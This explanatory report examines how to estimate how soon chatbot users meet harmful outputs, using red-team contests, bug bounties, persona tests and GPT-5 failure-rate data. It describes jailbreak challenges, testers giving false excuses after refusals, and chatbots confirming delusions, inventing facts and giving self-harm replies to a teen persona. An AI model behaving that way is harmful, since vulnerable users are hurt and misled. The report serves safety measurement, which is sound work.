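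| *Fake Friend* | Vulnerable teenager | Yes, and again after refusals | Minutes to harmful replies |
| ParentsTogether Action | Ordinary or vulnerable child | In some conversations they raised sensitive subjects | Harmful replies per hour |
| CCDH and CNN | Malicious teenager | Yes | Share of replies that helped |
| Steel and colleagues | Malicious user | Yes | Share of attempts that succeeded |
| GAO | Malicious user | Yes | Upper limit in hours |

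Some personas fit more than one category. Brad is closer to a curious teenager than to one in crisis. ParentsTogether Action's Emma has clinical depression, but she also wants to talk about *Star Wars*. The Character.AI conversations come closest to ordinary use because the child personas had interests beyond the dangerous subjects and the bots could lead the conversation. None of the tests followed someone who opened a general-purpose chatbot for homework help and kept using it for a month.

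### Turning a timed test into an estimate

A campaign group could keep the invented accounts and human testers but replace the list of dangerous questions with opening messages drawn at random from conversations that teenagers had agreed to share. Each tester would send one of these messages, then continue as the persona naturally would. Vulnerable groups would need separate samples. Testers would follow a written rule for responding to refusals, such as one honest rewording and no false excuses, and would count turns as well as minutes.

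The number of runs limits how precise the result can be. If the hazard is constant, the standard error of the average time is roughly the average divided by the square root of the number of harmful outputs observed. The error is therefore about as large as the estimate after one harmful output, and about 10% of the estimate after 100. Several testers should share the runs, because one person's writing style could otherwise shape every conversation.

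The results should include runs without a harmful reply. Suppose researchers test a chatbot from 100 accounts for two hours each, and 30 accounts receive a harmful reply, after an average of 50 minutes. The median time to a harmful reply is then longer than two hours, because the other 70 accounts received none. Reporting only the 50-minute average would be accurate but would omit those 70 accounts. A survival curve would show both when the harmful replies occurred and how many accounts received none. The analyst should report separately any run that a tester ended early because the conversation had become distressing.

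Researchers who grade their own conversations with a chatbot can introduce another bias. In *Fake Friend*, a second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements. This catches mistakes, but it doesn't remove the bias if all the researchers expect to find harm. Outside graders could read the transcripts without knowing which chatbot was tested or what the sponsor hoped to show. They would still need to know the child's stated age and anything else the persona had told the chatbot.

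The right comparison group depends on the claim. To show that a chatbot speeds up an attack, GAO would have to time people doing the same task with a search engine. To show that a chatbot is unusually unsafe for teenagers, a campaign group could send the same sampled messages to several chatbots, or to one chatbot from accounts registered to teenagers and to adults. Randomly assigning testers to chatbots would keep differences between testers from being mistaken for differences between chatbots.

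Such a study would be much larger than any of these timed tests. Suppose one chatbot gives 20% of users a harmful reply within two hours and another gives one to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 two-hour runs on each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 800 hours of conversation, 16 times as much as ParentsTogether Action recorded. At 30 turns an hour, each chatbot would answer about 12,000 messages. If it failed at GPT-5.4's average rate for self-harm, there would probably be no self-harm failures among them.

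## What public testing events and bug bounties reveal

The researchers who posed as users tested each product from a handful of accounts. In public events, hundreds or thousands of people test the same models, so they can find faults that a small team would probably miss. But organizers usually tell participants what to look for and reward them for finding it, so the results are hard to apply to someone who just wants help with a letter.

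### How many people it takes to find a fault

Suppose that a fault gives a harmful output to a share *q* of users within a certain amount of use, such as an hour. If *n* people drawn at random each use the system for an hour, the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is

*D*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A discovery curve shows how the chance of finding a fault rises with the number of testers. A hundred testers have an 87% chance of finding a fault that 2% of users meet, but only a 1% chance of finding one that 0.01% of users meet. To have a 95% chance, organizers would need about 150 testers for the more common fault and 30,000 for the rarer one. Among half a billion users, the rarer fault would still affect 50,000 people.

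Testers also have to recognize the fault. If they notice a harmful output only half the time, the 2% fault is as hard to find as a 1% fault, and the chance that 100 testers find it drops from 87% to 63%.

Longer sessions raise *q*, but extra hours don't help if the testers are not at risk of meeting the fault, so it also matters whom organizers invite. Someone who writes only in English could test a chatbot for a year without meeting a fault that appears only in Tamil. Suppose 1% of users write in a particular language and half of them would meet a certain fault within an hour. A hundred randomly chosen testers would have a 39% chance of finding it in that time, while seven speakers of that language would have a 99% chance.

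### Four exercises with different instructions

Between 2022 and 2025, organizers published enough detail about four large exercises to compare them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its early models. In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas tested models from eight organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organizers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, explains the rules, and their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the first results.

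The other two exercises looked for failures that follow innocent-looking requests. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers a search for cultural bias in nine Asian countries. IMDA ran the challenge with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

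| Exercise | Who took part | Task | Reward | Time | Attempts on record | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 324 US crowdworkers | Make an AI assistant behave badly | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | No fixed limit | 38,961 conversations | About 35%, by the workers' own ratings |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 visitors and invited students | Complete as many of 21 tasks as possible | Graphics cards worth about $4,500 for the top three | 50 minutes each | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submitted | 2,702 (42% of submissions) |
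| Adversarial Nibbler | 214 people, many from universities | Find safe-looking prompts that yield unsafe images | Leaderboard place, chance to publish | July to October 2023 | 12,087 different prompts, 1,241 submitted | About 31% of submitted prompt–image pairs |
| Singapore, in person | 54 experts on language and culture | Find bias while acting as a normal user | Points | Half a day | 2,209 flagged replies | 1,335 (60%) |
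| Singapore, online | 308 people from seven countries | The same | Points | 12 days | 3,104 flagged replies | 1,887 (61%) |

The success rates are not comparable because Anthropic's is a share of all conversations, while the others are shares of the cases that participants chose to submit. At DEF CON, accepted entries made up 42% of submissions but 15% of conversations.

### Crowds told to attack

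Anthropic's workers held open-ended conversations, most of them one to four turns long. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a pair would contain at least one harmful reply 9.75% of the time, so failures would appear almost twice as fast as for someone who sees one reply per turn.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with different words filled in. Nearly half of the conversations (17,739) were with a single model, because Ganguli and colleagues wanted its replies as training data. A different mix of workers or models could have produced a different overall success rate.

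The workers' ratings are also uncertain. When three reviewers judged 1,000 of the transcripts as successes or failures, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.49 out of 1.

These models are now far out of date, but the gaps in the crowd's findings are still informative. The models' training data included computer code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that worked but appeared in none of the workers' 38,961 conversations. For such faults, *q* was close to zero among these testers, so thousands more conversations of the same sort might not have revealed them.

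At DEF CON, participants received the 21 tasks in random order. If everyone used the full 50 minutes, they spent about 1,870 hours testing and produced one accepted failure for every 42 minutes of work. This average is not a typical time to first failure, because successes were unevenly spread. The three winners had a combined 58 accepted entries, while the average participant had 1.2.

Some of the tasks had little to do with safety, such as eliciting a mathematical mistake or a self-contradiction. According to ITPro Today, the organizers' 2024 report put the success rate at 76% of submissions for faulty math, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, compared with 20% for excusing human rights violations. Here too, the time to a first failure would depend heavily on what counts as harm.

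At the event, questions that contained a false assumption often drew a confident false answer. When one participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Many people ask questions based on mistakes, so they can trigger this failure without intending to attack the chatbot. By contrast, a well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

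OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary, which states that people who tell chatbots their preferences and personal circumstances may unintentionally steer the chatbots toward the answers they hope to hear. This could plausibly explain some incidental failures, but a contest cannot show how often it happens at home.

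A test open to the public can still differ from ordinary use. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot program in autumn 2024 whose red team was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled were asked to produce as many violations as possible, and the organizers chose the testers for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find faults, but each round of selection makes the testers less like the people who will use the product.

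### Crowds told to behave normally

Singapore's organizers asked for something closer to ordinary use. They told participants to "replicate normal interactions with an AI model" and gave examples of prompts that were too hostile. Participants flagged one exchange that began with a question many people could ask without meaning to test the model. The user asked in Mandarin what a father and mother in a Chinese family might each do on a typical weekend. In the model's answer, the father hiked with the children and did some home repairs, while the mother went dancing, then cooked dinner and did the housework.

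IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. The exercise shows that everyday requests can produce it, but the counts include only replies that participants flagged. The participants also spent half a day looking for this one type of problem, after training that included situations likely to bring it out. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to fix spreadsheets might rarely raise these subjects.

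The scoring system also limits what the exercise can show about time. Participants earned three points for a success on the first prompt, two on the second and one on the third, and were not supposed to go beyond three. This gave them a strong incentive to put as much as possible into the first message, and 86.1% of successes came within one turn. Those successes are useful for building single-prompt tests, which was one of IMDA's aims.

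Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but cautions that participants' command of each language affected the results. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences in how strictly they graded.

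Some prompts forced a choice, such as which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA acknowledges that the model may have picked a group because it was named first, and suggests reversing the order to check. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that in 2026 the organizers focused instead on leaks of private data from AI applications, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries.

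Participants in Adversarial Nibbler were trying to produce unsafe images, but had to use prompts that looked safe. Each prompt produced up to 12 images from several models, giving a participant up to 12 chances to get an unsafe one. Participants reported using no particular method of attack for half of the submissions. One prompt in the collection, "rock cleavage," produced nude images, though a geologist could type it innocently.

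Professional raters often disagreed with the participants about whether a prompt was innocent and whether an image was harmful. According to the breakdown that Quaye and colleagues publish, about 470 of some 1,520 entries combined a prompt that most of the five raters judged safe with an image that most did not. The disagreement was greatest over stereotypes. Participants submitted 407 images as examples of stereotypes or bias, and at least three raters agreed on only three of them. Participants submitted 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters agreed on 769. The researchers acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants, so they may have missed stereotypes that participants recognized from experience. Either way, the time to the first stereotyped image would depend almost entirely on who was judging.

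Unlike most contests, this one saved every prompt, including those people chose not to submit, and used a program to label every resulting image as safe or unsafe. An analyst could use these records to count how many prompts each of the 214 participants tried before getting an unsafe image, treating anyone who never got one as censored. Half of the participants tried seven prompts or fewer, while one tried about 7,161, more than half of all attempts. A survival curve would give each participant equal weight, so this person would not dominate the result. However, the curve would still describe people who were hoping to see unsafe images.

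Visitors to the first round's website came mainly from North America, with hardly any from Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a second round that involved communities in Sub-Saharan Africa. By the logic of the discovery curve, a few participants from a missing group may reveal more than many additional participants from groups already represented.

### Estimating the faults nobody has found

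A list of the faults found in a test doesn't show how many failures of other kinds users will meet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer based on the number of faults that appeared exactly once.

Suppose that failures of kind *i* occur with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at each turn. In *N* independent turns, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

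Σ *N* *p<sub>i</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

The expected total probability of the kinds that have not appeared at all is

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Apart from one extra factor of (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which is almost 1 for a rare failure, the second sum is the first divided by *N*. If *f*<sub>1</sub> kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next turn contains a failure of a new kind is therefore about

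*f*<sub>1</sub>/*N*.

Suppose graders read a million ordinary turns and find 12 kinds of failure, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next turn contains a new kind of failure is about four in a million. On a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be about 10,000 failures a day of kinds the graders had never seen. The estimate does not show how many unseen kinds there are. There could be 40 that each occur once in 10 million turns, or 4,000 that each occur once in a billion.

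The method assumes that observed and future turns are independent draws from the same pattern of use. Contest rules often undermine this assumption. Singapore's scoring gave extra points for exploits that nobody had repeated, and Adversarial Nibbler multiplied each person's score by a creativity measure. These incentives steer participants away from faults they already know about, so more faults appear exactly once and the estimate rises. Anthropic's workers reused templates, which has the opposite effect. Fifty near-copies of one attack can make a rare fault look common and the search look more complete than it is.

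A few very active people cause a similar problem, because one person's prompts tend to resemble one another. One enthusiast in Adversarial Nibbler supplied 566 submissions, about 37% of the total. To stop this person from dominating their analysis, Quaye and colleagues included only a random 147 of them and repeated the analysis ten times with different selections.

*N* is also often missing. If organizers keep only the successful entries, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*N* estimates the share of future successes that will be of a new kind, not how often a turn fails. Even a well-run contest predicts only what another contest with the same rules would find. Anthropic could not have learned about attacks on code from the estimate if none of its workers had a reason to try them.

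### Faults that people notice without being asked

Users sometimes find faults without an organizer. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named and studied this process in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. They describe how people notice a problem during normal use, tell others about it, and test their suspicions together. In one of their cases, Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Others then posted pairs of photographs to see which face the program would choose.

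Only the first failure in such a case is incidental. Once people start posting test photographs, they are looking for the fault, and the number of examples online reflects how many people joined in. Users discovered the problem, but measuring its size took a controlled test. Twitter's researchers later ran one and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people. The company stopped cropping most photographs automatically.

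No single user has reason to complain about a stereotype that shows only across many pictures, such as the male bosses in the earlier example. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports an experiment in which the training pictures for a program that recognizes emotions used only white faces for happiness and only Black faces for unhappiness. Participants did not notice the pattern. If users miss a bias that systematic, they could receive their first harmful output long before they notice one.

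Penn State also held a contest to see how people without technical training bring out bias in AI tools. According to the university's announcement, it ran for four days in November 2023 and was open to anyone with a university email address. Fifty-two people submitted 75 prompts for eight AI tools, and 53 gave reproducible results. For *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues analyzed the entries and interviewed some contestants.

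According to Penn State, the contestants' intuitive prompts were as effective as experts' technical methods. This is good evidence that causing biased answers takes no special skill, but weaker evidence about success rates, because the experts' methods came from earlier research and the contest had no expert group doing the same task. The entries also leave out failed attempts, since contestants submitted prompts that had worked. Like the DEF CON result about mistaken questions, the finding makes it more plausible that users get biased answers without trying to, but these contestants were trying.

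### What bug bounties count

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting faults that meet its rules. Anthropic has published fuller figures than most developers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month program in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten, but nobody found one.

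In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version in a challenge with eight questions arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Someone passed all eight levels after five days and an estimated 3,700 hours of combined effort. Three more people later did the same, and the winners received a total of $55,000.

The five days overstate the time to first harmful output, because a participant who reached the eighth level had already obtained forbidden answers on the first seven. Anthropic set a demanding target because it was most worried about a method that would work on many questions. For someone who needs only one dangerous answer, the relevant measure is the time taken to pass the first level.

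Even as a measure of complete success, 3,700 hours is a rough figure. If the chance of success per hour were constant, a first success after 3,700 hours would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1,000 to 146,000 hours for the true average. The chance was probably not constant, since participants learned as they went.

When OpenAI opened its general bug bounty in April 2023, it paid for security flaws and excluded complaints about the content of a model's answers. It has since held separate contests on particular dangers, including one in July 2025 that offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single method to make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Google announced in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 over about two years for reports about its AI products. It did not pay for reports of harmful content, and instead asked people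 to submit them through the feedback buttons inside each product.

These boundaries are reasonable for a security team, which wants faults that engineers can reproduce and fix, but they exclude many failures that ordinary users care about. If a chatbot gives a grieving person cruel advice and no attacker is involved, the exchange may not qualify for a reward. A program could therefore receive few valid reports about a product that often harms its users.

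A bounty's totals are also hard to interpret without the number of failed attempts. Twenty valid reports could follow 1,000 attempts on one model and a million on another. Few programs can count attempts made on a public product, because a bounty hunter's failed prompts look like anyone else's. Organizers can collect this number when they control the test. NIST, for example, asked the red teamers in its pilot how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took.

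Bug bounty programs commonly pay only the first person to report a fault, which discards information about how often people encounter it. If 40 people independently find the same fault in a week, it is probably common. But 39 of them earn nothing, and those who expect this may not report it. The fault can then look as rare in the records as one that a specialist found after a month's work. An analyst who applied the Good–Turing estimate to paid reports alone would find that almost every fault had appeared once.

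A bounty can reward evidence about how often a model fails if its rules require that evidence. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, describes how the 2024 event at DEF CON moved away from one-off prompts and toward reporting flaws in a single model. In *To Err Is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report that 495 hackers took part and that the organizers paid for evidence that the model's published documentation needed correcting. To disprove a documented refusal rate for a certain type of request, a participant has to count refusals as well as failures. A similar program could pay people to challenge a developer's published rate of incidental failure.

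How a developer responds to reports matters as well as how many it receives. In a commentary on another OpenAI red-teaming contest, Tech Policy Press called for greater transparency about how the company acts on the findings. Without that transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether reports fell because the product improved or because people lost interest.

### Reports from users

Of these sources, only user reports can include failures that come entirely from someone's own use of the finished product. They can also reveal subjects that testers neglect, as Google DeepMind's comparison showed for advice and recommendations.

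The number of reports depends on how many failures occur, how many of them users recognize and how many of those they report. In the earlier example, a million users encounter a total of 370 self-harm failures a day. If users report one failure in 1,000, the developer will receive about one report every three days. People in crisis may be less likely than others to fill in a form, and some may not see the reply as harmful.

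CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of OpenAI's online reporting form for users in the European Union. In September 2025, researchers opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes gave a false excuse. The next day, they used the form to report the 20 most harmful replies separately. After two weeks, they had received one response, which arrived seven days after the reports and did not identify which report it was about.

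The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a report will bring help or an explanation. But OpenAI could have reviewed the conversations without writing back, so the result doesn't show that it ignored the reports. All 20 also came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint and sent one answer. A stronger test would use separate accounts, spread the reports over several weeks and later check whether the same requests still produced harmful replies. Even if OpenAI does review reports, people who hear nothing have less reason to report again, which could reduce the value of future reports.

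A developer could estimate how many failures go unreported by grading a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the failures users had reported. If graders find 100 real failures and users had reported two of them, the reporting rate is about 2%, so 500 confirmed reports across the whole service would imply about 25,000 failures. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two matches, and its 95% range is about 7,000 to 200,000. Reports cover all traffic, though, so they may include failures too rare for any sample to catch. The developer would need a separate estimate for each kind of harm, because someone who gets an obscene picture is probably much more likely to report it than someone who gets a wrong dose and believes it.

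## How far failure under pressure differs from failure in ordinary use

Developers and outside testers know much more about how models behave under pressure than about how they behave in ordinary use. If the failure rate on hard prompts were always the same multiple of the rate in ordinary use, anyone could divide by that multiple to work out how long an ordinary user would go without a harmful output. Nobody can check whether this holds for most models, because at most one of the two rates is public, but Williams and colleagues published both for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

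### GPT-5.4 on hard prompts and in ChatGPT

The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rate on OpenAI's hard prompts, called Challenging Prompts, with its failure rate in ChatGPT traffic from March 2026. It covers the nine types of disallowed content that have both figures. The ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

| Type of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real use (share of turns) | Ratio |
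|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.1102% | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | about 150 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 0.0159% | about 180 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 0.0123% | about 280 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% | about 330 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | about 350 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.0114% | 0 |
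| Extremism | 0% | 0.0046% | 0 |

No single factor converts the failure rate under pressure into the rate in ordinary use. The rate in real use implies an average of about 27,000 turns before a user's first self-harm failure. An evaluator who knew only the self-harm score of 1.3% and borrowed the ratio for sexual content would estimate about 4,700 turns. Using the ratio for graphic violence instead would give more than 90,000.

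The problem is worse in the last two rows, because no multiplier can turn a failure rate of zero into a positive one. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about extremism, yet it produced 4.6 extremism failures per 100,000 turns in real use. If that rate held for all 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT handled each day in mid-2025, there would be about 115,000 such failures a day.

A separate factor for each type of content would not solve the problem either, because the ratios change from model to model. For hate, the ratio was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2. For self-harm, it was about 1,300 for GPT-5.1 and 350 for GPT-5.4.

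The hard prompts give some idea of which failures are common. Harassment and sexual content are near the top of both columns, and self-harm and extremism are near the bottom. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.78, where 1 would mean the nine types are in the same order and about 0 would mean the orders are unrelated. That is more agreement than chance would usually produce, but nine types from one model are a small sample.

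### Past failures, not attacks

OpenAI based the hard prompts on difficult real conversations, not on attacks. The table therefore compares typical requests with the kind that had already led to failures, rather than ordinary users with attackers.

Real traffic also includes some people trying to make the model fail, and nobody has published what share of the failures they cause. If they caused half of the failures involving graphic violence, the rate for everyone else would be about 7 per 100,000 turns instead of 13.7, and the ratio would be about 2,500 instead of 1,200.

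Choosing past failures is enough to produce a large ratio, even without attackers. Suppose each request has its own probability *p* of a harmful reply. A developer collects requests that failed and runs the same model on them again. A request enters the collection in proportion to *p*, so the average failure rate in the collection is E[*p*²]/E[*p*], where E means the average over all traffic. The failure rate in traffic is E[*p*], which makes the ratio

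E[*p*²]/(E[*p*])².

If every request carried the same risk, the ratio would be 1. If all the risk were spread equally over one in every 1,000 requests, the ratio would be 1,000, whatever the value of *p*. A high ratio is therefore a sign that failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request, which fits the earlier evidence that risk is uneven.

The ratios in the table don't measure this concentration exactly, because OpenAI built the prompts around the failures of earlier models and deliberately made the set difficult. A newer model may handle the old cases well and fail on others, which could explain the result for non-violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, so a developer who looked only at those prompts might have thought the problem solved, but failures in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns.

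### Whether hard prompts predict the direction of change

A developer might not need a conversion factor if hard prompts at least predicted whether a new model will fail more or less often than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested this on 27 changes, covering nine types of content in each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They also tested deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with the new model, in the same way.

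| Change in the rate in real use | Cases | Hard prompts right | Deployment simulation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| By a factor of 1.5 or more, leaving out extremism | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

For large changes, simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where all the models had a perfect score. The researchers counted these ties as wrong, which is reasonable because a tie gives a developer no warning. But they mean the prompts were too easy to detect a change, which is different from predicting the wrong direction.

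In the other three cases, the hard prompts predicted a change in the opposite direction from the one seen in real use. In two of them, help with violent wrongdoing became less common in real use while failures on the hard prompts increased. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns, while the hard-prompt rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In the third, sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2, although both methods predicted a fall.

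Simulation's whole advantage on large changes therefore comes from five cases, three of which were ties. On smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, though some of those changes were too small to have a meaningful direction. For example, the self-harm rate went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict the size of GPT-5.4's failure rates from its hard-prompt scores. For each type of content, they fitted a line,

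log *q* = α log *x* + β,

where *x* is the failure rate on hard prompts and *q* is the rate in real use. They had only three earlier models to fit it to. In seven of the nine types, the estimate was within a factor of about two of the real rate. The two bad misses were the types on which GPT-5.4 had a perfect score. The line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns for non-violent wrongdoing, when the real rate was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, when the real rate was 4.6.

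Most rates changed little between models, so the seven good estimates are less impressive than they look. For five of the nine types, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate than the hard prompts did.

The researchers had registered a formal test of whether simulation would forecast the size of these rates (not the direction of change) better than the hard prompts. With the forecasts they fixed in April 2026, before seeing the results, simulation did better in eight of nine types, and the probability of so large an average advantage arising by luck was about 0.6%. They then found a mistake in their calculation of the hard-prompt estimates. Correcting it cut simulation's lead to six of nine types and raised that probability to 4.7%. This is still below the usual 5% threshold, but they caution that the corrected result does not count as confirmation,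 because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

### Why a stress test and ordinary chats can rank models alike

The best evidence that behavior under pressure carries over to ordinary use comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who found a rank correlation of 0.97 between 11 models' results on WildChat and on Anthropic's Petri. The rankings matched this closely even though WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats, while Petri creates artificial multi-turn conversations that try to bring out serious misconduct, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight.

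Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, stress tests and everyday chats would each be a good guide to how a model behaves in the other. Alternatively, common faults may dominate Petri's overall score. A model that invents facts, follows instructions badly or agrees to too much will lose points in a high-stakes scenario as well as in a casual chat. In that case, the agreement would show little about the rare and serious failures Petri was built to find.

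A third possibility is that the models' ages account for much of the match. Newer models tended to score better on both tests, and any two tests with that pattern will produce similar rankings. The ranking also depends on what the WildChat grader, an OpenAI model, classified as misaligned, because it was given no list of forbidden behaviors. Replacing it with another OpenAI model reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models, but a grader from another company might have reversed more.

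Agreement is weaker for particular kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds, first using WildChat and then real traffic, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Both sources are ordinary conversations, so rankings from a stress test would probably match those from real traffic no better.

This helps explain how the near-perfect match can be consistent with the hard prompts' poor record on the direction of change. The 11 models came from several developers and differed widely in overall quality, whereas the hard prompts were used to detect a change in one type of content between two successive models from the same company. A stress test may distinguish a much safer model from a much less safe one without showing whether self-harm failures will become more common in the next release. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether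 the best model's users typically go a month or ten years without a harmful output.

### The denominator matters more than the attack

Three other studies report rates that are easy to misread without knowing their denominators. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) gave 39 models prompts about dangerous subjects, first in plain form and then rewritten as attacks. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with the company's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

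| Study | The rate is a share of | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Plain prompts about dangerous subjects | A reply that breaks the benchmark's safety standard | 20.1% |
| Goel and colleagues | The same prompts rewritten as attacks | The same | 39.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' questions to specialists | Advice that could cause severe harm | 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model |
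| Sharma and colleagues | Consumer conversations with Claude | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |

Rewriting the prompts as attacks doubled the average failure rate. The effect was largest for hate, where failures rose from 11.1% to 36.8%, and smallest for sexual content, where they rose from 40.7% to 47.1%. By comparison, GPT-5.4 failed 60 to 1,200 times as often on hard prompts as in everyday traffic, counting only the seven types where it failed on both. The models and standards differ, so these increases aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the overall failure rate may depend more on how often people raise a dangerous subject than on whether they disguise the request.

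Each of the 1,200 plain prompts concerns one of 12 hazards, such as weapons or self-harm. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, describes these prompts as the conditions of a "naïve, non-adversarial user", but they represent such a user only when the user brings up one of those hazards.

The average also understates what a determined attacker can do. Goel and colleagues gave every attack technique equal weight, so the average includes techniques that made almost no difference. An attacker would choose the most effective technique and keep trying. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack than on the plain prompts. All 39 were anonymous open-weight models from 2025, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

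The medical study shows that failure rates can be high without any attacker. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists. Physicians selected cases that were detailed and clinically significant, disguised them to protect patients, and kept 100. They made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. The questions are realistic for a doctor with a puzzling patient, but the study doesn't measure how often a member of the public would receive dangerous advice.

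More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. The automated grader often marked an action as missing if the model had only implied it. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the models. A reply can therefore count as harmful even if it leaves the patient better off than no reply.

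The time to first harmful output depends heavily on whether omissions count as harmful. At the rates Wu and colleagues found, which include omissions, the first potentially severe error would come after an average of about 34 cases with the safest system and four with the least safe. If only harmful recommendations counted, the times would be much longer.

The Claude study comes closest to measuring incidental failure in ordinary use. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and screened out those in which the user showed malicious intent. It found severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied made-up information. If every conversation carried that same risk, the median user would reach the first such conversation after about 900. If conversations averaged five turns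 and each affected conversation contained one bad reply, the rate would be about 15 bad replies per 100,000 turns.

The rate varied by subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. If the 8% applied independently to each conversation, half of the people who used Claude only to discuss relationships would have had one by their ninth conversation. But this standard is much looser than the severe one, and includes conversations in which a user repeatedly lets Claude decide what is right or what to do.

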